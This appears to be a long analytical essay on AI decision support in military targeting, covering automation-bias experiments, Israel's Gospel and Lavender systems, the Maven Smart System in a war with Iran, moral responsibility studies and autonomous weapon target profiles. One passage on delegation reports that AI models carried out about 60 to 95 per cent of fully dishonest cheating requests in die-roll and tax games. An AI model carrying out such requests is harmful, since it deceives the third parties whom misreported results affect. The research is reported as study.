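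An interface's appearance seems to matter less than the kind of advice it gives. When Holbrook and colleagues replaced their talking humanoid with a camera-equipped machine that displayed its answer in a text box, participants still reversed their answers in 65.1 per cent of disagreements, against 67.9 per cent with the humanoid. In that experiment, though, the machine answered the same question as the participants, who then had to answer again, and being asked twice may itself prompt people to reconsider. The Australian labels, by contrast, named objects and left the gunner to decide what they meant. Advice on moral questions, such as how many deaths a target is worth, may have a different effect again.

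### Training, explanation and a pause before the advice

Armed forces can choose how to train their people and design their software, though not how uncertain the battlefield will be. Nearly everybody recommends training. The IAPS policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems* recommends it for operators, commanders and technical staff, and Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita want users to meet set standards before they qualify. They contrast this with Tesla, which sent drivers a safety update with a written summary they could ignore, and did not test them.

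Horowitz and Kahn found that reliance on the machine peaks among people who know a little about AI. If individuals follow the same pattern as they learn, a one-day course could raise a wary recruit's reliance to that peak. But the study compared different people at one time and did not follow anyone through a course, so individuals may not follow this pattern. None of the five experiments randomly assigned people to training, so nobody can yet say which lessons work. Practice at the task itself might help more than lessons about AI, since people who can identify an aircraft need less advice.

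Explanation has better evidence behind it, but so far that evidence is about aversion. The Israeli participants relied on the software more once they could see more of the information behind its proposals, which is an improvement if the proposals are good. If a proposal is wrong, a list of supporting details could make it more convincing, as the bags and jugs did in Kabul. A proper test would attach explanations to correct and incorrect proposals and check whether people became better at telling them apart. The research that Kahn and colleagues review supports designs that make people verify the advice independently. An officer can check a statement such as "this phone was at the warehouse on Tuesday" but has no way to check a bare "confidence 87 per cent". The same research suggests that explanations which are too simple, or too demanding, can increase misplaced trust, particularly among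 people who know little about AI.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest slowing people down. Software could require a period of thought before it displays its recommendation, or display it only on request. Such measures reduced overreliance in a study of people planning healthy meals, a very different task from choosing targets. They also take time, and armies buy these systems largely to save time.

Better software would help, though less than the drop in its error rate suggests. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review that found people made more automation errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Suppose one system is wrong 10 per cent of the time and its users miss 40 per cent of its errors, so 4 per cent of all cases go wrong. A better system is wrong 1 per cent of the time, but its users have grown used to it and miss 80 per cent of its errors,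 so 0.8 per cent of cases go wrong. The better system still leads to far fewer mistakes, but its users are less able to catch the errors that remain, which is a serious problem if a single error can kill a family or bring down an airliner.

### What a survey cannot reproduce

The experiments differ from war in ways that could bias the results in either direction, but two differences may make people look more vigilant than they would be at work. First, the advice in Horowitz and Kahn's task and in Holbrook's was wrong about half the time. No army would keep such a system, and users of a good one see a long run of correct proposals that teaches them to stop checking. Second, participants formed their own opinion before they saw the machine's advice. An analyst whose list of targets comes from software sees the machine's advice first, and Jervis's work on expectations suggests that it will affect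 how the analyst interprets everything else.

None of the five studies measured errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no warning. In the West Point study, participants who received no advice moved straight to the next aircraft, so the researchers could not observe such errors. This gap matters because automated watchkeeping invites this kind of error.

The participants were also calm, rested and safe. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to finish the survey, while the platoon in Khowst had been fighting for twenty hours. Exhausted people can hold less in mind, so they may rely on a machine to save effort. Or they may ignore it because it contradicts the danger they feel, as the Vincennes crew did. A survey cannot show which they would do.

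Soldiers who know that researchers are watching, and that nobody will die, may take more care than they would on a long shift. Reports of very quick approvals of software-generated targets in Gaza seem to conflict with the aversion that the Israeli experiments found, though the accuracy of those reports is in dispute. Both could be true, because an officer deciding alone in an experiment has no quota, waiting commander or standing procedure. Kahn and colleagues make a related point about responsibility for errors. If an army's procedures tell operators to trust an algorithm more than it deserves, the operators who obey are not showing a personal bias, and training them to be sceptical will not change the procedures.

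The participants were also mostly beginners. Kahn and colleagues recommend testing sergeants, officers from other services and people in mid-career, whose experience could make them either better at spotting errors or more confident in their own mistakes. Researchers would learn even more from records, kept on systems already in service, of each recommendation, the person's decision, the time it took and what investigators later learned about the target. Such records were not available for any of the five experiments, and the armed forces that hold them have good reasons to keep them secret.

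## Speed and volume in choosing targets

Horowitz and Kahn showed each participant ten aircraft and set a time limit for each. On a military staff, software largely determines which of the many buildings, vehicles or people under surveillance an officer sees, and the more it proposes, the less time the officer has for each. Even an officer who personally approves every strike may only be choosing from a list that software drew up.

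One night in 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, three farm labourers were driving home from an olive press. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the Americans watching the area had missed their vehicle, but image-recognition software detected it and the ground commander called in an attack. Two of the men were killed and the third lost his right arm. The US military rejected the survivor's claim. The software correctly detected a vehicle and a person decided to attack it, but without the detection nobody would have faced that decision.

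### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's army uses a program called Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) to look for buildings and other structures that militants may be using. According to a Washington Post investigation that the NZ Herald republished, Gospel draws on hundreds of algorithms that search intercepted messages, satellite images and social media. One scans satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide digging around buried rockets. A former officer said such tools did a week's work in 30 minutes.

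Analysts check the targets Gospel proposes, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the "target bank", a list of places ready for attack. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff who had backed the project, boasted that analysts used to find 50 new targets in Gaza a year and that Gospel produced 100 a day. In November 2023, less than four weeks into the war in Gaza, the army itself announced that Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets.

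The other program, Lavender, reportedly gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant. Human Rights Watch (2024) believes that Lavender, or a tool built on the same technology, uses positive-unlabelled learning. The program learns from a group of suspected militants and a much larger group whose status is unknown, though ideally it would have confirmed examples of both militants and civilians. It finds traits that the suspects share and gives higher scores to other people who have them. These traits may include being in a chat group with a suspected militant, or often changing phones or addresses. People who have fled their homes also change phones and addresses often, so these two traits are poor evidence in a war.

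According to press reports that Human Rights Watch cites, officers choose the score above which a person counts as a possible target. Lowering that threshold from 90 to 80, for example, adds people to the list. They resemble known militants less than the people already on it do, so the program is probably wrong about a larger share of them.

### How long officers looked at each name

Six Israeli intelligence officers described the Lavender program anonymously to two news outlets. According to +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), the program marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. About two weeks in, staff checked several hundred of its results by hand and found that 90 per cent were right. The army then let officers act on the results without looking at the evidence behind them. One senior officer, "B.", reported spending about 20 seconds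 on each name, just long enough to confirm that the target was a man.

The IDF (2024) rejects this account. It says Lavender is only a database, that a person's inclusion in it is not sufficient grounds for an attack, and that staff must assess each strike individually.

The Washington Post's sources said that about 300 soldiers worked round the clock in the army's target centre, and that vetting one proposal took anywhere from three minutes to five hours. They said the army required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to support a Lavender result before the war, and cut this to one when the war began. One soldier said that poorly trained troops sometimes attacked people without any corroboration.

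Kahn and colleagues, citing the Post, conclude that the early reports of decisions made in seconds were likely incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders were willing to accept. They are probably right that checks lasting seconds were not the general practice. But another of the Post's sources said, as B. did, that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male. Practice may well have differed between units and from week to week. Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the army used these tools, and nearly all the detailed testimony on either side is anonymous or official.

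B.'s figures suggest that lack of time was not the main reason the checks were so short. B. handled "dozens" of names a day. Checking sixty names at 20 seconds each takes 20 minutes, and an officer who did nothing else in an eight-hour shift could have spent eight minutes on each. B. had other duties, but the simpler explanation is that the rules required nothing more. B. also said that superiors shouted for more targets, and that on days when too few people scored high enough, the officers attacked at a lower threshold. If so, commanders wanted a large number of targets, and the software made it easy to produce them.

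Commanders also relaxed the rules on civilian risk, separately from any change in software. The New York Times found that, immediately after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the Israeli army let mid-ranking officers order strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk, according to AAP's *Israel loosened rules at start of Gaza war*. A strike on a wrongly identified person was therefore more likely to kill others too.

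### Maven and the strikes on Iran

The American counterpart is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 to help analysts search drone footage. The system now puts many kinds of intelligence on a single map. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), commanders can use it to list targets by type, rank them by importance and choose a unit and weapon for each. After a strike, it can read the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

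Kahn and colleagues cite research on the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps in which 20 people using Maven performed about as well as the unit of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. With the same staff, a headquarters using Maven could give each target more attention or process many more targets.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to military statements collected in Defense One's *First 24 hours of Trump's war on Iran, by the numbers* (2026). That is about one every 86 seconds, but staff had prepared a target list before the war, so this was not the rate at which they found and approved targets. According to Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, claimed on television that one person had done this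 work in two weeks, and that half as many targets had taken 50 to 100 people six months in an earlier war. Sankar had a commercial interest in the claim. If it is roughly true, it matters more than the pace of the first day because it indicates how much human attention each target got before the strikes began.

Information gathered in advance can also be out of date by the time of the strike, as seems to have happened with the school US forces struck in Minab that day.

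The pace then slowed. By the third week US forces were striking 300 to 500 targets a day, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), and they had struck more than 13,000 by the 38th day. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* suggests that the rate of adding targets probably fell as the original list ran out, because staff must identify and validate each new one. So even with Maven, human checking seems to have limited the pace somewhat. In July the campaign's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Washington that the list was mostly exhausted, according to officials cited by Axios.

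Cooper had said in March that people would always make the final decisions on "what to shoot and what not to shoot", and that AI cut some work from hours or days to seconds, DefenseScoop reported. Both statements can be true, but the Pentagon has published no figures on how long a person spent on each of the 13,000 decisions.

### Counting wrong approvals

A simple formula shows why the number of proposals matters:

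wrong approvals = proposals × error rate × share of errors missed

Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets in a day, 10 per cent are wrong, and the officers who check them miss half of the errors. They would approve 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.5 = 50 wrong targets. If the same software proposed only 20 targets and the officers were equally careful, they would approve 20 × 0.10 × 0.5 = 1 wrong target.

The error rate is the same in both cases, at 5 per cent of proposals, so each strike would be no more likely to be a mistake than before if officers caught the same share of errors. They probably would not, because they would have less time to check each proposal. If 20 officers each spend ten hours a day on checking, they can give each of 20 proposals ten hours of an officer's time, but each of 1,000 proposals only 12 minutes. In ten hours an officer can watch a building, compare sources and ask a colleague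 to argue the other side, while in 12 minutes an officer can read a summary, which the software may have written.

| | 20 proposals a day | 1,000 proposals a day |
|---|---|---|
| Officer time per proposal | 10 hours | 12 minutes |
| Wrong approvals if officers miss half of the errors | 1 | 50 |
| Wrong approvals if they miss 20% with ten hours and 80% with 12 minutes | 0.4 | 80 |

The percentages in the last row are invented to show how the two effects multiply. Fifty times as many proposals lead to 200 times as many wrong approvals, because the share of proposals that end in a mistaken strike rises from 2 to 8 per cent.

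More accurate software helps, but it has to be much more accurate to make up for the higher volume. If officers still miss half of the errors, a system that proposes 1,000 targets needs an error rate of 0.2 per cent or less to cause no more wrong approvals than the 20-target system does with an error rate of 10 per cent.

Lavender's reported figures show how far the formula depends on its inputs. If 10 per cent of 37,000 names were wrong, the list contained about 3,700 mistakes, and a check that removed only women would have left nearly all the men among them. This figure does not estimate wrongful deaths, because the army did not attack everyone on the list, and it denies that a list of people to kill existed. The 10 per cent is also uncertain. A sample of several hundred can measure an error rate to within a few percentage points, but only at the threshold in force at the time, and B. said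 that the threshold moved. The staff had also checked for affiliation with Hamas, which is not the legal test, since a police officer or clerk may work for Hamas without being a fighter.

### When lawful targets are plentiful

Shereshevsky is more worried about the proposals that are correct. International humanitarian law permits some attacks but never requires an army to attack. Armies have usually struck fewer targets than the law allows, sometimes because commanders thought a strike would be wrong or pointless and sometimes because they could not find more targets. Shereshevsky and his fellow legal scholar Yuval Shany argue that software removes the limit on finding targets and so erodes the restraint that the law assumes. In their hypothetical example, a human staff finds 100 lawful targets a year and a system finds 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year.

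The proportionality test does little to limit the total number of civilians killed, because a commander applies it to one attack at a time. Suppose an army carries out 5,000 strikes, each on a military target and each expected to kill two civilians. Every commander may reasonably judge that two deaths are not excessive for destroying a rocket store. Together the strikes would kill 10,000 civilians, but the test never requires anyone to weigh that total against what the campaign has achieved.

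Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, makes the harsher accusation that AI gave mass bombardment only "the appearance of thousands of legally defensible decisions". Shereshevsky's argument would apply even if every decision really were lawful.

Gaza provides some evidence for the argument. According to the Post, the target bank ran low early in the war, and two people familiar with the operation said that Gospel refilled it, so the bombing could continue without a break. With older methods, the army would have had to slow down, wait for analysts or bomb with less information.

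The argument is weakest on the third possibility, because an army determined to destroy a great deal may do so without good targets. Air forces burned much of Hamburg and Tokyo in the Second World War without targeting software. In Gaza the army also removed a limit on the total number of civilians its strikes could endanger each day, according to Al-Quds, which summarised the New York Times investigation. That decision about how much harm to accept required no software. Shereshevsky acknowledges that the argument is theoretical and that nobody knows whether armies in bitter urban wars would destroy much less without these systems.

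The war with Iran suggests that a military can also run out of targets. Cooper's list ran out even though Maven could produce new lists in minutes, presumably because there were only so many radars, launchers and headquarters to find. Targets become almost unlimited when commanders widen the definition of a target, as they reportedly did in Gaza by including the most junior militants. One of +972's sources called these militants "garbage targets" because killing them made little difference to the fighting.

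A long target list can also give commanders a false idea of how the war is going. Steven Feldstein, a former US official who studies the military use of AI, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Nearly nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region. The number of targets struck is easy to report and rises every day, but it is a poor measure of whether the enemy is closer to giving in.

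Shereshevsky and Shany suggest a stricter proportionality rule for strikes that rely on such software. The law could presume a strike unlawful if the expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed number, or permit such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky admits that states would struggle to agree on what a high-value target is, and that the enemy might respond by hiding more of its forces among civilians. A stricter rule would also give armies a reason to deny using the software, and the Israeli army already describes its tools as aids for cross-referencing.

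### Whether the time saved goes into checking

Supporters of these systems reply that speed and care need not conflict. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) argues that software can take over technical details and leave people more time for larger questions, such as whether a strike is lawful. The Israeli army makes the stronger claim that its tools have reduced collateral damage. Some of the time saved clearly protects people. In the war with Iran, AI cut the time needed to get a threat warning to an aircraft's cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, according to a general cited in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*.

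For targets, the reply holds only if the number of strikes doesn't rise to use up the time saved. Suppose preparing a target takes ten hours by hand and one hour with software. The 20 officers in the earlier example have 200 hours a day, enough to prepare 20 targets by hand. With software, they can prepare the same 20 and spend nine more hours checking each one, or prepare 200 with no extra checking. Whoever sets the daily quota makes that choice.

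The available evidence from Gaza points to the second choice. Yossi Sariel, who commanded the Israeli signals intelligence unit that championed these tools, had written of a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. An officer who sees people as the bottleneck will use the saved time to get more targets through. A soldier also told the Post about a program for judging whether buildings were empty enough to bomb. It compared the number of phones connecting to a nearby cell tower with the usual population, and showed a green light if no more than 25 per cent of residents seemed to remain. The count missed children without phones and people whose batteries were dead. If four in ten of those still at home had no working phone, a reading of 25 per cent would mean that about 42 per cent of residents were there. The soldier thought that without the program the army might have phoned residents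 to check whether they were home, which would have been slower but more accurate.

Figures on civilian harm could show whether the extra accuracy or the extra volume matters more, provided they cover both the average strike and the whole campaign. If software cut civilian deaths per strike from two to one while the number of strikes rose from 20 a day to 200, deaths would rise from 40 a day to 200. Critics could correctly say that the software had led to more killing, even though the army would also be right that its strikes had become more careful.

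Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that what matters most is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". Shabibi tried to check, as an outsider, the results in Somalia, where US forces introduced Maven's algorithms in December 2017, and found no evidence that the algorithms reduced civilian harm. Reported harm rose. But the number of strikes that used the algorithms is secret, and President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier that year, so the algorithms may have had little to do with the increase.

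Armies could do much better with their own records, because they can measure every term in the formula. They know how many proposals their software makes. They can find the error rate by thoroughly investigating a random sample, as the Israeli army reportedly did once for Lavender, and repeating this whenever the threshold changes. The share of errors that officers miss is harder to measure, but armies could adapt a method from airport security, where scanners sometimes add the image of a weapon to a harmless bag to test whether the screener notices. A targeting staff could add proposals that it knows to be false to the daily list, count how many its officers approve, and remove them before any strike. Running the test on quiet and busy days would show how much worse the checking gets as the list grows.

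## How responsible people feel when a machine shares the decision

An officer who has 12 minutes for each proposed target can use the time to check it or can approve it without checking. Critics of targeting software worry that it encourages officers to approve targets unchecked because it makes the decision feel less like their own. If software had recommended the shot in Khowst, Ramos might have felt less responsible for it and looked less carefully before he gave the order. Psychologists have studied whether people feel less responsible much more than whether they take less care.

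### Measuring a feeling

People who flip a light switch normally feel that they turned on the light. Psychologists call this feeling of causing an action and its effects the sense of agency. *Rethinking personhood and agency* points out that people can feel in control when they are not, and can feel no control over events in which they play a central part.

Researchers can measure felt responsibility explicitly by asking people to rate it, for example on a scale from −100 to 100. But people may shape their answers to look good or to match what they think the researcher hopes for.

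The implicit measure of agency relies on an illusion about time. A participant presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later and estimates the gap. People tend to judge the gap as shorter when they pressed the key voluntarily than when something else moved their finger, an effect called intentional binding. Researchers therefore take a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

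Researchers disagree about how far to trust intentional binding as a measure of people's sense of agency. The measure relies on people's estimates of the time between an action and its result, such as a tone, which tend to be shorter when the action is voluntary. Seghezzi, Parés-Pujolràs and Haggard (2025), in *Intentional binding decreases during learning*, had people learn by trial and error when to press a key to harvest an imaginary crop. In some conditions the effect weakened as they learned, although learning gave them more control. A 2019 meta-analysis that the paper cites found that voluntary action shortens the estimates, but so do other things, such as how predictable the tone is. Research on machines has a further problem, because in *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* the estimates tracked people's sense of agency when they acted with another person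 but not with a computer.

### Cadets as drone operators

A Belgian and French team has run a series of experiments in which military cadets play drone operators and decide whether to attack. *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023) reports the pilot, which tested 31 cadets. Each saw a radar grid showing groups of allied soldiers and, in most trials, one enemy. If the cadet spared the enemy, five allies died. In the hard trials, attacking carried a 10 to 50 per cent risk of killing 10, 20 or 30 allies nearby. If 20 allies faced a 20 per cent risk, attacking would kill four on average, one fewer than holding fire. At a 40 per cent risk, it would kill eight.

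The cadets worked with basic visual help, then with a scale showing the risk to allies, and then with software that recommended whether to attack. On average, they rated their own responsibility at 84 with basic help, 72 with the risk scale and 59 with the recommendation. Yet they did not attack significantly more or less often, and they spent about as long on the hard cases. They chose the option with the lowest expected losses in 94 per cent of all trials with basic help and 96 per cent with the recommendation.

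This is less reassuring than it looks, because the experiment could not have detected carelessness. The software always recommended the option with the lowest expected losses, so a cadet who obeyed it without thinking would have done perfectly. The advice also had little room to improve the cadets' choices. By the numbers they were given, attacking was the best choice in seven of the 15 hard cases and tied with the alternative in one more. The cadets attacked in 54 per cent of the hard cases, or about eight.

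In the main experiment of *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), cadets decided whether to attack by weighing the presence of enemies against the risk of collateral damage. They made some decisions alone, some with an "aggressive" AI adviser and some with a "conservative" one. In the morally difficult trials, the AI's input influenced whether they attacked. The cadets rated their responsibility lower with either AI than alone, so an army probably could not prevent this effect just by making its software cautious.

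The implicit measure showed a stronger sense of agency in difficult trials than in easy ones. This is compatible with the lower ratings, which compare deciding with an AI to deciding alone. People may feel more strongly that a grave choice is their own act and still, when asked, assign part of it to the machine. In the pilot, the implicit measure showed a weaker sense of agency in difficult trials, but a programming flaw may have spread the gaps before the tone unevenly across the types of trial.

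In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) then added time pressure, giving 36 cadets and officers either 15 or 4 seconds to decide. The shorter limit was tight, since cadets in the pilot took 4.6 seconds on average over hard cases. Responsibility ratings averaged 75 without AI and 69 with it, and 73 with the longer limit and 71 with the shorter one. The researchers had expected hurried participants to rely more on the AI and so decide differently. But the only influence on decisions to attack that they report is the type of trial, so the lower ratings are not evidence that haste made anyone defer to the AI.

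The 6-point fall with AI is also much smaller than the 25-point fall in the pilot study. Participants in the pilot study gave a rating only once, at the end of each block, when the kind of help was the obvious thing to comment on, which may have exaggerated the effect.

All these experiments leave out the commander. Research on civilians has found that people who follow an order to hurt someone have a weaker sense of agency than people who choose freely. In *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* (Tricoche, Rovai and colleagues, 2025), an experimenter ordered 53 Belgian cadets and 56 civilians to give electric shocks to another person's hand, at five cents a shock. The researchers told both groups that they could refuse, and the cadets refused less often. Military training and the chain of command may therefore already weaken people's feeling that a decision is theirs, and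 nobody knows whether a machine's advice weakens it further.

### A robot's advice on whose lives to save

*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) measured how far an adviser changed people's decisions, which ratings of responsibility do not measure. Sixty-two US military cadets spent three months in a simulated command centre with an assistant that gathered intelligence, checked targets and analysed threats. The assistant was a humanoid robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21.

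Afterwards the cadets faced an imaginary war in which they had to divide the deaths between soldiers and civilians. The five options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians, with about 6 million deaths, to the reverse, with about 4 million. After each cadet answered, the assistant recommended in writing the option with the fewest total deaths, which was to sacrifice all the civilians. Thirty cadets, or 48 per cent, changed their answer. The share was almost the same whether the assistant was a robot (20 of 41) or a person (10 of 21).

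The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to minimise civilian deaths. Of the 30 cadets who had changed their answers the first time, 28 (93 per cent) did so again, and 16 returned to their original answer. Six cadets who had ignored the first recommendation also changed their answers. Every change in this round was towards sparing civilians.

The experiment had no group that answered three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers simply because they were asked again. All the cadets also received the two recommendations in the same order, and the second was closer to what most had wanted at the start, so there is no way to tell whether they followed the most recent advice or welcomed a reason to return to their own view. With groups this small, the experiment could also have missed a modest difference between robot and human advisers. But a dissertation by Wolff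 also found that AI and human advice influenced moral choices to a similar degree. In its first study, however, advice to follow a moral rule was effective, while advice to save the most lives had little effect.

One cadet wrote "I do not trust the morals of a computer", and several others with the robot expressed similar doubts, but the robot's group changed their decisions as often as the other group. In each round, no more than 8 per cent of the explanations amounted to simply following the assistant. Most cadets gave reasons of their own, such as the number of lives saved or a soldier's duty to protect civilians. Tossell and colleagues did not ask how responsible the cadets felt, but people who give their own reasons for a choice may well feel fully responsible for it, even if an adviser prompted it. If so, the cadets' decisions changed but their sense of responsibility did not, whereas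 people in the Belgian pilot felt less responsible but decided much as before.

### Cheating through a machine

Experiments outside war give better evidence that people behave worse when a machine does part of the work. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues paid people for the die rolls they reported, from one cent for a 1 to six cents for a 6, so they could earn more by lying. About 95 per cent of those who reported ten rolls themselves were honest.

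Other participants had a simple program make the reports for them. When they had to write explicit rules, such as what to report after a 2, about 75 per cent stayed honest. When they chose a set of example reports for the program to learn from, about 50 per cent did. When they only turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15 per cent did.

Köbis and colleagues' explanation is that people dislike seeing themselves as cheats. Someone who writes a rule to turn every 2 into a 6 is plainly lying, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit leaves the false reporting to the program. When participants wrote instructions in their own words, one told the AI to do what it thought was right but added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad", according to Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI*.

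The 15 per cent figure overstates the effect somewhat, because six of the dial's seven settings counted as cheating. Anyone who hesitated and left it in the middle was therefore counted as a cheat. The main pattern still held when the researchers looked at the reported numbers instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

The vagueness of the instruction made more difference than whether it went to a machine. When people wrote instructions for the dice game in ordinary language, they asked for about as much cheating from another person as from an AI. In a tax game, they told AIs to declare 83 per cent of their income and people to declare 85 per cent. Humans and AIs differed more in how often they obeyed. Human agents carried out only 25 to 40 per cent of fully dishonest requests, even though refusing cost them money, while the AI models carried out roughly 60 to 95 per cent. The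 models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. The result still supports the philosophers who fear that a ruler with obedient machines would meet fewer refusals, although refusing to misreport a die roll takes far less courage than refusing to shoot.

The threshold that Israeli officers reportedly set for Lavender works somewhat like the dial in the dice game. An officer who lowers it gets more names without having to write "attack people we are less sure about". But participants in the game knew the true roll and kept the profit. A targeting officer may believe that the extra names are militants, earns nothing from each one, and works under orders and a legal duty to verify targets. It is reasonable to expect that vague controls make it easier for people to ask for things they would not spell out, but the percentages from the dice game are weak evidence of how often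 officers do so.

Another experiment, *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, links this behaviour to how responsible people feel. Participants divided money between themselves and someone else and could involve an AI in the decision. Those who involved it gave away less, and those who held the AI more responsible were more likely to involve it. Generous people were more likely to involve it than selfish ones, perhaps because it would have bothered them more to keep the money by their own decision alone. Choosing conscientious officers may therefore not be enough to prevent this behaviour. These are correlations, however, and some people may have blamed the AI afterwards to excuse what they had already done.

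### Moral buffers and lost practice

The engineer Missy Cummings, a former US Navy pilot, proposed in the 2000s that the screens people use to control weapons can act as a moral buffer. The screen distances people psychologically from the harm they cause, and if software also recommends the action, they can tell themselves that the computer decided. An Israeli intelligence officer who had used Lavender described a similar effect to the Guardian. The officer said that everyone in the unit had lost people on 7 October, and that the machine "did it coldly", which "made it easier".

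That remark could mean that the officer suffered less or that the officer checked less, and Cummings's idea covers both. The lower ratings in the Belgian experiments are good evidence that software can buffer people's feelings. It may protect them less from other people's judgement. In *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior* (2025), observers held selfish people who had followed an AI's advice more responsible than those who had followed a human's, but punished both groups equally.

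A buffer acts at the moment of decision, whereas moral deskilling, the loss of moral judgement through lack of practice, takes years. The philosopher Shannon Vallor, who applied the idea to armed forces in 2013, argues that people learn moral judgement like a craft, by practising and by watching others who are good at it. Suppose software estimates the civilian deaths for every strike and marks each strike as acceptable or not. A lieutenant who starts out with this software may approve thousands of strikes without ever deciding how many civilian deaths destroying a rocket store would justify. Twenty years later, as a general, the same person may have to judge a case that the software handles badly.

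The best evidence that relying on automation weakens human skills comes from manual tasks. Salatino and colleagues cite research in which cockpit automation eroded airline pilots' ability to fly by hand. Moral judgement might decay in the same way, but this is harder to test because there is no agreed correct answer against which to measure the decline. Tossell and colleagues could not look for early signs of it because they gave cadets the dilemma only after three months with a robot, not before. The cadets' first answers followed the pattern earlier researchers had found in other people, with most choosing a compromise between soldiers and civilians, so the three months had at least not produced unusual answers.

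Vallor's argument also depends on what work people still do. If software handles the clear cases and passes the doubtful ones to an officer with time to think, the officer may get more practice at hard judgements than before.

### Killing at a distance

The idea that distance makes killing easier is much older than AI. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s, an experimenter told participants to give a man increasingly strong electric shocks, which were fake. About 65 per cent went to the maximum when the man was in another room, 40 per cent when he was in the same room, and 30 per cent when they had to force his hand onto the shock plate. In a 2017 study, Abraham Rutchick and other psychologists found that people killed more insects, or believed they did, when they operated the killing machine remotely than when they were next to it.

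Evidence from war is weaker. The former US Army officer Dave Grossman argued in the 1990s that soldiers resist killing most strongly at close range. He relied partly on a claim by the Second World War historian S. L. A. Marshall that at most about a quarter of American infantrymen fired their weapons in combat, but later historians found little sign that Marshall had collected the data to support it.

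Drone crews can suffer psychologically from their work, even though they may kill people thousands of kilometres away and go home the same day. In a US Air Force survey of 1,084 drone operators, published in 2014, 4.3 per cent reported symptoms consistent with post-traumatic stress disorder. A 2013 study of Air Force medical records found that drone pilots received mental health diagnoses about as often as pilots of crewed aircraft, after adjustment for differences such as age and earlier illness.

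Drone crews can feel distress despite being far from their targets, probably because distance matters less than what a person can see. A drone crew may follow a man for days, watch him with his children, and keep the camera on the site after the missile lands. A bomber crew is much closer to its victims but sees none of them. An officer who checks a list of names produced by software may be an hour's drive from the target but see only a score and a summary. The distress of drone crews is therefore poor evidence that such an officer will feel the same.

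Distress is poor evidence that someone decided carefully. Some of it comes from night shifts and long hours, which drone operators have often named as their main sources of stress. A person can also approve a strike hastily and be distressed by it for years.

### Whether less responsibility means less care

Few studies measure both how responsible people feel and how carefully they act. Holbrook and colleagues recorded how often people gave way to a robot, but the main results do not include how responsible they felt. Köbis and colleagues asked participants about moral emotions and found no clear pattern in the answers, even though behaviour differed sharply between methods of delegation. Feelings and conduct may be less closely linked than the theory of moral buffering implies.

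Feeling less responsible could help in some cases. An officer who feels very guilty about an earlier mistake may hesitate over a strike that would protect a town, or may refuse to look closely at evidence that would make the mistake more painful. Someone who feels that colleagues and software share the responsibility may find it easier to admit doubt. No experiment described here tests this, but it is no more speculative than the claim that people who feel less responsible will check less.

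Researchers could use the same false target proposals that measure how many errors a targeting staff misses to help settle whether officers who feel less responsible also check less carefully. They could present some proposals as coming from software and others as coming from colleagues, and record which files the officers opened, how long they spent and which proposals they approved. After each decision the officers would rate their own responsibility. If those who felt less responsible also opened fewer files and approved more false targets, armies would have good reason to treat a falling rating as a warning. If not, the ratings would still matter for officers' health and their willingness to admit mistakes, but armies could learn little from them about the danger to people in a targeted building.

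## What a person still decides when a weapon selects its own target

An officer reviewing a list of proposed targets can at least reject individual ones. An autonomous weapon finds its target only after launch, so the people who launch it have to judge the attack before they have seen the target.

A person still picks the target profile, the description an object must match before the weapon attacks it. They also set the area the weapon may search, how long it may search, and how many weapons to send. They decide whether to launch and, if a radio link still works, whether to call the weapon back or switch it off.

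### How each choice widens or narrows the attack

A warship's automatic gun and a loitering drone can both select their own targets. The gun shoots down incoming missiles. The drone circles over an area until its sensors detect something that matches its target profile, then dives into it.

The gun's radar measures an object's speed, height and course. If the crew set it to fire only at things that fly low, very fast and straight at the ship, hardly any civilian object will match. But many attack drones are no faster than a light aircraft. To stop those too, the crew have to lower the speed threshold, and private planes and rescue helicopters may then match.

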